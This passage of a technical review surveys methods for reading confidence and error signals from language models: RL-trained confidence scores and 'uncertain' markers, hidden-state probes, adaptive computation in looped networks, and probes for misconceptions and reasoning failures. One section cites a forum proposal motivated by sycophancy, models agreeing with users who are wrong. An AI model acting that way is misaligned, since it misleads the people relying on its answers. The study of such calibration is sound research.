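If $c$ is below a threshold, a program passes the question to a larger model. On MMLU, Llama3-8B matched the accuracy of Llama3-70B by passing 39% of the questions to the larger model, and this halved the response time. With the answer probabilities of a fine-tuned model as the score, it had to pass 90%. On three other datasets, it had to pass 40 to 65% of the questions with the tokens and 70 to 80% with answer probabilities.

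The gains carried over only partly to new questions. After training on a different dataset, OpenbookQA, the same model had to pass on 70% of MMLU questions. Chuang and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which fits Mistral's results (from 70% to 75%) better than Llama's.

The calibration results are hard to interpret. On GSM8k, Llama's scores had an ECE of 0.019, which is close to perfect calibration, and a Brier score of 0.400. A perfectly calibrated signal can't have a Brier score above 0.25, so under the usual definitions these two figures can't both come from the same scores.

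### A score after the answer or a marker during reasoning

A token that follows the answer can't improve it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One states a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, and the other writes the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever its reasoning seems unreliable. This marker is spelled with existing tokens, so the vocabulary doesn't change. Both versions were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

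For a stated confidence $p$, the reward is $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. This equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. The expected reward is highest when $p$ equals the chance $a$ of being right. That maximum is $a^2$, so the reward favours accuracy as well as honest confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of $0.09$ if it always states 0.3, and $-0.27$ if it always states 0.9.

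In the marker version, a right answer earns 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earns −2 without a marker and 0 with one. Using more than two markers also loses points. If $a$ is the chance of a right answer, the expected reward is $7a - 2$ without a marker and $3.5a$ with one. These are equal at $a = 4/7$, so the marker gives a higher expected reward whenever $a$ is below about 57%. The rewards thus define the marker as meaning that the chance of a right answer is below that threshold, although Guo and colleagues don't describe it this way.

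Confidence training cut the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 from 88.6% to 3.9%. Average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and how often the model succeeded on repeated attempts at the same question rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

Simpler methods did worse on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a set that requires combining facts:

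| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Another table in the paper, also with 500 questions and an accuracy of 27.4%, gives the trained model an ECE of 0.133. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 is about 3.5% in one summary of all five datasets and 34.9% in another. The two figures would be consistent if many wrong answers had a confidence of exactly 0.5 and only one count included them.

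The results for the marker depend on the reward. An earlier version gave 5, 1, 0 and −1 points for the same four outcomes, which makes the marker worthwhile only below a 20% chance of success. The last two columns below follow from the rates that Guo and colleagues report for 1,100 questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a marker | Right answers with a marker | AUROC of the marker |
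|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 29.7% | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |
| Earlier reward | 48.7% | 61% | 16% | 0.73 |
| Final reward | 46.6% | 76% | 36% | 0.70 |

The model trained with the final reward caught more errors, mainly because it wrote the marker more often. It separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the model trained with the earlier reward, and only a little better than the untrained model.

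The gain in accuracy may also come partly from better formatting. Accuracy across six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the grading program reads the last line of each response, and the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Assuming that no response without such a line was marked correct, accuracy among the responses that had one fell from 30.0% to 28.5%.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to mark a false step that does no harm. In one example, the model correctly names tellurium after wrongly stating that its discoverer found it in copper ore from the Ural Mountains. It was found in gold ore from Transylvania. The response contains no marker, and Guo and colleagues present it as the desired behaviour. In another example, the model correctly says that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then adds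 a marker because England hasn't won since.

### Using the signal to trigger retrieval

Guo and colleagues also used both signals to decide when a program should look up documents and have the model answer again. With the marker, a probe of the hidden states around it makes the final decision. They tested 2,500 questions from five datasets:

| Method | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
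| Untrained model, no retrieval | 0% | 25.9% |
| Untrained model, always retrieve | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier adaptive method | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained confidence score | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

Both trained models retrieved less often than DRAGIN and got more answers right. Some of this advantage may come from better answers or formatting instead of better decisions about when to retrieve. Triggering retrieval at random for the trained models, at the same rates, would separate these explanations. The test also doesn't use the marker's main advantage, which is that it appears before the model has settled on an answer, because every method completed an answer before retrieving.

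The paper's count of errors that reached retrieval is also doubtful. It reports that 576 of 653 wrong answers did, but by its own counts only 499 wrong answers contained a marker.

### Different traces in the layers

Guo and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, token by token. Confidence training mostly changed the probabilities of the confidence digits, while marker training also changed the probabilities of the words around the marker. They also compared the hidden states at these positions before and after training, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. Similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer for the confidence score but fell steadily in the late layers for the marker, even though training had changed the weights of both models by similar amounts.

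Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens an existing structure, while marker training builds a new internal state. The first conclusion agrees with the evidence that models store confidence before anyone asks for it. The second is less secure because late layers strongly influence which token comes next, so learning to write an unfamiliar string could change those layers whatever the string meant.

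Replacing hidden states at single positions didn't settle the question. Replacing the state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, and replacing the one at the marker had less effect than replacing one at a random point in the reasoning. Guo and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that the model assembles its confidence over the whole response. If they replaced the state at the digit itself, a small effect is unsurprising, because a transformer predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous position.

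Probes found more information in the hidden states than the marker conveys. Among responses with a marker, a probe at layer 16 separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe of the untrained model, applied before the answer, caught 86% of that model's errors and falsely flagged about 28% of its right answers. In the same comparison, the trained marker method caught 88% and falsely flagged about 25%. Training therefore seems to have made the model express in its text a signal that a probe could already detect nearly as well.

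### Tuning a model to use calibrated language

A forum post proposed doing this with ordinary words in place of a special token. Its author was concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Rewarding a model for accepting a correction may teach it to accept any correction, so the author wanted models to state beliefs and revise them in the light of new evidence. The procedure has five steps:

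1. The model answers a question.
2. A second model turns each factual claim in the answer into a separate question.
3. The version of the first model from before instruction tuning gives a probability for each claim.
4. The second model rewrites the answer so that its wording matches these probabilities, for example by adding "I believe" to a claim at 70%.
5. The first model trains on the rewritten answers.

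The third step relies on the finding that base models are often better calibrated than tuned ones. The author had not tested the procedure and listed several ways it could fail. A model may need to commit to an answer to reason well, deciding which claims need hedging is hard, and hedged language may have little effect on invented facts.

This proposal has a different goal from the rewards in Guo and colleagues' study. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ordinary calibration from faithful calibration, in which stated confidence matches the model's intrinsic confidence. A model that is sure of a falsehood and says so is faithful but wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* targets faithfulness directly and reports an advantage of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

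### Whether the token is only a style of speech

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can learn to express doubt as a style. It might learn which topics and phrasings usually come with a marker and add one in those cases, without using any information about its own state.

The marker's behaviour on different datasets could have come from a model that had merely learned to hedge on multi-step questions. On MuSiQue, a difficult set of such questions, the trained model wrote the marker in 95% of wrong answers but also in about 85% of right ones. On TriviaQA it did so in 72% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. But a model that followed its reward would also produce this pattern. The trained model answered only 6.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so few of them can have had the 57% chance of success above which the reward favours omitting the marker.

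Comparisons between models further support the objection. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a few shared estimates of difficulty, with a different threshold for each model, largely explain differences in stated confidence. On three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier using features of a model's written reasoning about its confidence beat the model's own verdict. Ackerman found that decisions in the Delegate Game usually followed the entropy of a model's answers more closely than its confidence ratings did, so a model's behavior may be more informative than its stated confidence.

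The best evidence against the objection comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper on Llama-3.1-8B. It tests the idea that models already contain a weak signal of uncertainty, which training connects to their reports and decisions. In one task the model states its confidence, and in the other, the Delegate Game, it answers or defers. The measure of uncertainty comes from the probabilities of the answer options in a separate run. The paper makes four predictions, and its results support all of them:

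| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence follows answer uncertainty before training on the task | Above chance in the pretrained model, and better after instruction tuning and fine-tuning |
| Training transfers between reports and actions | Training on answer-or-defer labels improved stated confidence |
| Training makes answer uncertainty easier to decode from the hidden states behind a report | It did, and the directions for stated confidence and answer certainty were aligned |
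| Changing the hidden states along these directions changes the reports | It did, while accuracy stayed largely the same |

The second result is hard to explain as imitation of a style of speech, because the labels contained no confidence statements to imitate, but a shared estimate of difficulty could explain it. The fourth result links the model's report to an internal state, because the intervention changed the report without much effect on the answers. However, the signal reflects the model's uncertainty between options, not whether its answer is correct.

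Training a model to express confidence in one way doesn't always improve how it does so in another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to give a numerical confidence for one question or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Improvement on one task did not carry over to the other, though it should have if both used the same internal estimate.

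None of the special tokens has equally strong evidence. The "I don't know" token and the routing tokens were trained on each model's own errors, which ties their labels to the model but doesn't show what information the model uses to produce them. Guo and colleagues' probe shows that information about errors is present near the marker, but their interventions don't show that this information causes the model to write the marker. One could test this with the Llama study's method, by pushing hidden states towards certainty and checking whether the marker disappears while the answer stays the same.

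A written marker of confidence or doubt can affect a model's later decisions, and a misplaced marker may affect them as much as an accurate one. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences expressing confidence or doubt into the reasoning of models that could either answer a question or hand it to a tool. In all 18 experiments with open models, the models delegated more often after doubt than after confidence. In 16 of the experiments, first-person sentences had at least as much effect as sentences attributed to an expert. Without an inserted sentence, the models delegated questions they would have got wrong only slightly more often than questions they would have got right (a median difference of 5.6 percentage points).

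## Looped networks and the effect of architecture

A marker that a model writes can influence only the tokens after it. A looped network applies the same layers several times before it produces each token, and each pass starts from the result of the previous one. A confidence signal computed in the first pass could therefore still change the token the network is about to write.

### The halting unit

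Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added an early signal of this kind to recurrent networks. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once for each input. Graves let the network repeat the update on the same input and added a halting unit that determines when to stop. After the $n$-th update, when the state is $s^n$, this unit computes

$$h^n = \sigma(W_h s^n + b_h)$$

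The network stops at the first step $N$ where these values add up to at least 0.99. It then passes on a weighted average of the states from all the steps:

$$s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p^n s^n, \qquad p^n = h^n \text{ for } n < N, \qquad p^N = R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h^n$$

Suppose the halting unit gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the network stops after the third update. That update's weight is the remainder, $R = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the weights add up to 1. If one entry of the state was 1, 2 and 4 after the three updates, the value passed on is $0.2(1) + 0.5(2) + 0.3(4) = 2.4$. The network averages the outputs with the same weights.

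Training would favour ever more updates if they were free, so Graves added a penalty of $\tau(N+R)$ to the loss $L$, which is $3.3\tau$ in the example. Raising an earlier halting value shifts weight to that step from the last one. For $n < N$, the slope of the total loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}(y^n - y^N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(s^n - s^N) - \tau$$

where $y^n$ is the output after $n$ updates. The first two terms estimate how much worse the predictions become when step $n$ counts for more and the last step for less. Training raises $h^n$ if this harm is smaller than $\tau$. The halting unit therefore learns whether further updates are worth their cost, which is different from whether the answer is likely to be right. Its value can be high because the network has already solved the problem or because more computation wouldn't help.

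Graves's test on Wikipedia text illustrates the second case. The network made extra updates at spaces, commas and full stops, but not on two ID numbers, where surprisal and entropy were both high. Rocki hoped surprisal feedback would provide this distinction between hard and unpredictable text. However, the evidence is a plot of one passage, and the extra updates barely improved the predictions. They helped much more on artificial tasks, such as reporting whether a list of up to 64 bits contained an odd number of ones. On that task, the network's error rate was almost 40% with a single update and below 5% with the halting unit, provided $\tau$ was 0.03 or less.

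The results depended heavily on $\tau$. Graves also describes a failed version in which the penalty was the expected number of updates. Networks learned to put most of the weight on the first step, which kept the penalty low, but made the state at the last step so large that it still dominated the average. The halting values therefore no longer showed which step mattered. A confidence signal that affects a network's reward could lose its meaning in the same way.

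Later networks still use the idea from Graves's experiments. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) attaches a halting score to each unit of a feedforward network, and *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) uses one in a recurrent network for images. Ouro, a recent family of looped language models, has an exit gate with a similar purpose.

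### Predicting success from the first 48 tokens

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* probed one of these models, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. Kirin kept the model's weights fixed and took the hidden states after layers 24, 36 and 47 in every loop, averaging each over the tokens read. Each of these 12 points had 2,048 activations, so the probe's input had 24,576 values.

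Length and token confidence already predict correctness to some extent, since long solutions go wrong more often. On GSM8K, using only the text up to the line that gives the final answer, these two baselines together had an AUROC of 0.731, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.797. But models often state their conclusion before that line. In a set of synthetic logic problems, 56% of the answers had already given the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could succeed by checking an answer instead of predicting one. The GSM8K test was also flawed because it cut the text where the reference number first appeared, so the cut depended on the label.

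Kirin therefore ran a new test on the logic problems, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. Every text had the same length, so length could no longer help. The probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

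A probe that only recognises hard questions could also get this result. To test this, Kirin generated 1,164 harder problems and gave the baseline six facts about each: the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. This is a strict baseline, because nobody would know the correct option for a new question.

| Information available to the predictor | AUROC across questions |
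|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.734 |

The gain from adding the hidden states to the full baseline has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. Earlier versions of the analysis hid the effect of difficulty, partly because they mistakenly compressed the baseline features together with the thousands of activations, which left the baseline features with almost no weight.

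Comparing two responses to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin took pairs in which one response ended correctly and the other didn't. The probe gave the correct response a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The full baseline did so in 52%, as expected, because the question features are identical for both responses. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the particular attempt.

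That information seems to concern when a response states its answer. In most of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It may be detecting responses that are about to conclude too early. The signs are also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The result didn't clearly carry over to GSM8K, where the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, or to a related Ouro model, where it ranked 57%. Both intervals include chance.

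### What the extra loops change

Because the same layer runs four times, Kirin could test when information about answer quality becomes readable. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where chance was 28%. At layer 8, they succeeded 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third. The 40% is barely above the roughly 34% that a probe trained on shuffled labels reached at the same point, and Kirin couldn't find out why that probe beat chance. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth loop worked about as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop itself. The first loop therefore seems to hold the same information in the same form, but more weakly.

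Looping isn't necessary for such a signal. Probes on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, picked the best answer 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Ouro on the same questions. The models differ in too many ways for the gap to be strong evidence about the effect of looping.

A natural use for the signal, and the one Graves had in mind, is to spend more computation where it is needed. Ouro-RLTT solved 38% of 50 logic problems with one loop and 84% with two, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Kirin used a probe or Ouro's exit gate to choose which problems got more loops, and compared the results with random assignments of the same mix of depths. At 19 budgets on two models, the probe never placed in the top 5% of random assignments and the gate did so once, no more than expected by chance. Ouro's developers had reported that the gate beats a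 fixed depth, but they used it to choose a depth for each token and compared that with giving all tokens the same depth. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a direction to push the hidden states in, and none consistently improved the answers.

### Removing output confidence from a probe's target

Kirin treated token confidence as a competing predictor. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, instead removed it from what the probe learns to predict. Carmichael, an independent researcher, worked with ordinary transformers processing Wikipedia text. The loss $\ell_i$ at each position is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. A linear regression predicts this loss from the highest next-token probability, $\hat p_i$, and the size of the hidden state, $\lVert h_i \rVert$. The label records whether the actual loss was higher than predicted:

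$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - (a + b\,\hat p_i + c\,\lVert h_i \rVert), \qquad y_i = 1 \text{ if } \epsilon_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

If the regression predicts 1.2 nats at some position and the actual loss is 2.0, the label is 1, however confident the model was. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from hidden states in the middle layers. Carmichael then measures the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing the part of each that the two controls can predict. Carmichael calls this correlation observability.

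In the smallest GPT-2 model, these corrections reduced the ordinary correlation from 0.549 to 0.282, or by 49%. The average reduction across 13 models from six families was 57.7%, and only Gemma 3 1B, at 21%, was below 48%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 60.3% for 14 models.) More than half of what a typical probe picked up was therefore already available from the output. These percentages apply to next-token loss and may differ for the correctness of answers, but any probe result without such a control could be inflated in the same way.

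The highest probability alone is also a fairly weak control. Adding entropy as a control reduced GPT-2's correlation further, to 0.196. In a separate test at GPT-2's best layer, the correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140 after Carmichael controlled for the output of a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer.

The correlation that remains after controlling for entropy can also be interpreted as evidence that the model has information its output doesn't use. If the model's next-token probabilities made the best possible use of its hidden states, its expected surprisal at every position would equal its entropy, and no probe of those states could predict the loss any better than entropy does. Carmichael calls models with high observability "healthy", but by this argument some of their signal is information they could have used to predict better.

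### Which models keep the remaining signal

Carmichael's main comparison uses Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text in nearly the same way:

| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
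| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The two models with 24 layers and 16 heads have by far the lowest values. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a deduplicated version of the text, reached 0.100. Using more flexible probes or probing other layers didn't bring any of these models up to the level of the rest.

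The signal was present early in training, with a correlation after 256 steps of 0.315 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.297 in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Both correlations fell below 0.15 at around step 16,000, and only the smaller model's recovered for good. The larger model kept improving at predicting text and ended up better at it than the smaller one. This fits the idea that the larger model had learned to use information it previously left unused, although even larger models kept their signal.

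Carmichael reports a probability of 1 in 28 that an arbitrary pair of the eight models would show such a large gap, but the two lowest values will always give the largest gap. It is more surprising that these values belong to models with the same numbers of layers and heads. Two pairs in the table match in this way, so the chance is 2 in 28, or about 7%. The extra 1.4-billion model strengthens the case somewhat, but no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't show whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters.

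Other model families suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden-state size, but their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. The correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while for Llama it fell from 0.286 at 1 billion to 0.091 at 3 billion. The paper's title claims more for architecture than these comparisons support.

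A model's errors can also still be detectable when the value is low. Guo and colleagues' probe caught most of the errors of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The probe could use information that the output also contains, which is fine for catching errors.

In Carmichael's own test of error detection, the difference between models nearly vanished. A token counted as an error if its loss was above the median, and the probe and output confidence each flagged the 10% of tokens they rated worst. Errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 9.8% of all errors in Qwen 2.5 7B and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, which supposedly lacks the signal. The figure for GPT-2 was 10.8%, but random flags would have caught 8.1%, because two independent sets of flags seldom overlap.

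### Training towards a compact state

All these probes depend on what ordinary training happens to leave in a hidden state. A transformer has little reason to gather everything relevant in one place, since later tokens can look up earlier positions through attention. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training objective that gives it such a reason. The goal is a belief state, a summary $b_t$ of the text so far that is as good as the text itself for predicting everything that follows:

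$$P(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

During training, a small network receives the transformer's final hidden state $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the next hidden state, $h_{t+1}$. The loss penalises both the distance between the predicted and actual states and the difference between the token probabilities they produce. The two networks are trained together, so the transformer's states become easier to predict from one another. After training, the transformer can run without the small network.

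Teoh and colleagues prove that perfect training would make $h_t$ a belief state, meaning that $h_t$ alone determines the probability of every possible continuation of the text. The state $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token. Given $h_t$ and that token, the small network gives $h_{t+1}$, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the text.

In one experiment, transformers learned from taxi routes through Manhattan. Two routes to the same junction, with the same destination, should leave a model in equivalent states. With the new objective, the model continued both routes identically in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary training, and its hidden states used about 53 effective dimensions instead of 160. On short children's stories, linear probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from the hidden states of a model trained with the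 new objective than from those of an ordinary transformer. The benefits are less clear at larger scale, where the average benchmark score for models with 1.3 billion parameters rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

A belief state would be a good place to look for a confidence signal, because it determines the outcome distribution. An ordinary hidden state has to determine only the next token, so a probe at one position can miss information stored elsewhere. But the outcome distribution may be hard to compute from the belief state, since the hardness results for exact sums also apply. A belief state also describes only which text will follow, so if a model is certain to write "Sydney", the state doesn't have to contain any sign that the answer is wrong.

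Teoh and colleagues didn't try to read confidence or correctness from these states, and they list the structure of the states as an open question. Training the same correctness probe on two models that differ only in this objective would directly test whether the objective affects how well correctness can be read from the states. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the method might help estimate value in reinforcement learning, where the value of a text is likewise tied to its value one token later. They also cite Herrmann and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers to predict their own later hidden states and used the prediction error as a measure of how interesting the computation was. This error is a kind of surprisal about the network's own state instead of the next token.

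### Where each architecture leaves room for a signal

A recurrent network carries everything forward in one state. A number added to the update, such as Rocki's surprisal, can therefore influence all later steps, and a single probe can in principle find whatever the network has kept. However, training has to process the text one step at a time. Next-latent prediction is meant to give a transformer a similar state without step-by-step training, but the transformer can still use attention to bypass that state.

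A looped network can use a confidence signal before it outputs a token. After the first pass, a program could compute the entropy of the next-token distribution and supply it to the second pass. The output of Graves's halting unit, by contrast, weights the finished states but is not an input to the next update. The two-run Llama design approximates feeding a signal into a second pass by returning activations to the model from outside. If the direction for answer quality is the same in every pass, one readout could work for all of them. But looping takes more computation per token, and Ouro must also store attention data for 192 combinations of layer and loop at every position.

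An ordinary transformer can't send the output of its upper layers back to its lower layers while processing the same token. It is better suited to storing a signal at one position and retrieving it later, as Gemma does at the line break after an answer.

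## Where internal signals miss errors

An internal confidence signal would be most useful when a model's output shows no sign of a mistake. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, its output entropy is low and repeated samples will mostly agree. The hidden states may still indicate that the answer is wrong, but that depends on the kind of question and on what caused the mistake.

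### Common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for such a sign with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. Each question comes with right and wrong answers. They gave a model a question and one answer, took the hidden state at the last token, and trained a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested the probe on questions that were not in its training data. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of three scores from the model's output. Two of these are P(True), which is the model's own judgment of the answer, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

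| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

On ordinary questions, the advantage almost disappears. A second comparison used Qwen2 7B and an even simpler classifier of its hidden states:

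| Questions | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (factual claims to check) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The two comparisons give P(True) different scores on TruthfulQA for the same model, but both are far below the probe's.

P(True) is the fairest comparison here because it scores a particular answer. Semantic entropy scores a question, and any score computed from the question alone would be the same for its right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues also tested the probe on answers they supplied, which may differ from those the model would write.

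Part of the probe's success could come from the wording of the answers. Length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrases of answers to unseen questions. But a paraphrase makes the same claim as the original, and many true answers about misconceptions may make similar claims, such as that nothing much happens to people who crack their knuckles. A classifier trained on the text of the answers would be a stronger control.

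### What the labels have to supply

A model makes confident errors when its training text repeats a misconception, as in Wagner and Abend's flat-Earth example. When asked whether such a claim is true, the model will probably rely on the same misconception. P(True) can therefore have an AUROC below 0.5, which means it ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

The same training text usually also contains corrections, so a network could represent a claim as disputed even while its output follows the majority. That would explain why a probe can find a difference, although Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation.

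A probe needs labels from outside the model to use this difference. When Cho and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the probes failed to separate right from wrong answers, because they had learned to detect uncertainty and the model's uncertainty about its misconceptions was low. A method that looks for a truth direction in contrasting statements without labels had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.85 on the four models in the first table.

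The number of labels can be small. Like the trivia direction, the simpler classifier starts from the average hidden states of right answers, $\mu_c$, and wrong answers, $\mu_i$, here compressed to a few dimensions. It scores a new state $x$ by its distance from each:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

The classifier assigns a confidence of 0.73 to a hidden state at a distance of 2 from the right answers and 3 from the wrong ones. For Qwen2 7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labels, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. The labels only determine which differences between hidden states count as signs of truth, so they can't help with a fact that the model never learned.

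The difference also seems to have little effect on what Qwen2 7B writes. Pushing the model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed the share of wrong answers from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Pushing them along random directions had almost no effect, so the probe's direction does influence the answers, but most of the errors remained.

### A calibrated signal that misses the errors that matter

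Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a signal gives each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3:

| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 about common misconceptions | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| 740 others that the model finds easy | 0.9 | 720 | 20 |
| 200 that the model finds hard | 0.3 | 60 | 140 |

Of the 800 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 720 (90%) are right, and of the 200 with a confidence of 0.3, 60 (30%) are right, so the expected calibration error is zero. The AUROC is 0.78, and withholding the low-confidence answers cuts the error rate from 22% to 10%.

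But all 60 misconceptions get through, and they make up three quarters of the 80 remaining errors. They may also do the most harm, because a reader who shares the misconception has no reason to check the answer. Recalibrating the signal can't separate them from the other 740 answers with the same score.

Catching the misconceptions requires a second source of information. Suppose a probe trained on marked misconceptions flags 45 of the 60 misconceptions and 37 other high-confidence answers, 36 of which are right. Withholding every flagged answer loses those 36 right answers but leaves 718 answers with 34 errors, an error rate of 4.7%.

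### Failures in long reasoning

Something similar happens with real reasoning models. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters make 144,000 attempts each at hard mathematics problems. They sorted the failed attempts by whether the model could still have succeeded. At roughly every second step of a failed attempt, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations to estimate the value $V_t$, the chance of a right answer from there. They then took the highest value at that step or any later one:

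$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

An attempt counts as beyond rescue from the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. If the values at five successive steps are 0.6, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0, the attempt is beyond rescue from the fourth step, not the second, because the value rises back to 0.4 at the third.

This gives three kinds of failure. An attempt is unrecoverable from the start in a capability gap and stays recoverable throughout in a near miss. In the third kind, the attempt is recoverable until one fatal step, which the paper calls a PIT.

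Subhnil and colleagues trained a correctness probe on the hidden states from two layers at each step to see which failures an ordinary confidence signal catches. The probe is well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one. They count an error as missed if the probe's last estimate of the probability of correctness is 50% or more.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
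|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These figures are compatible with good calibration because only about a fifth of the attempts failed. Near misses were also rare, making up about 5% of the smaller model's failures in one training set. With that mix of failures, the probe missed roughly 70% of all the smaller model's errors.

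Much of what the probe detects is also visible in the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and the advantage was smaller than that for both models. The probe still adds some information, because combining its score with the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

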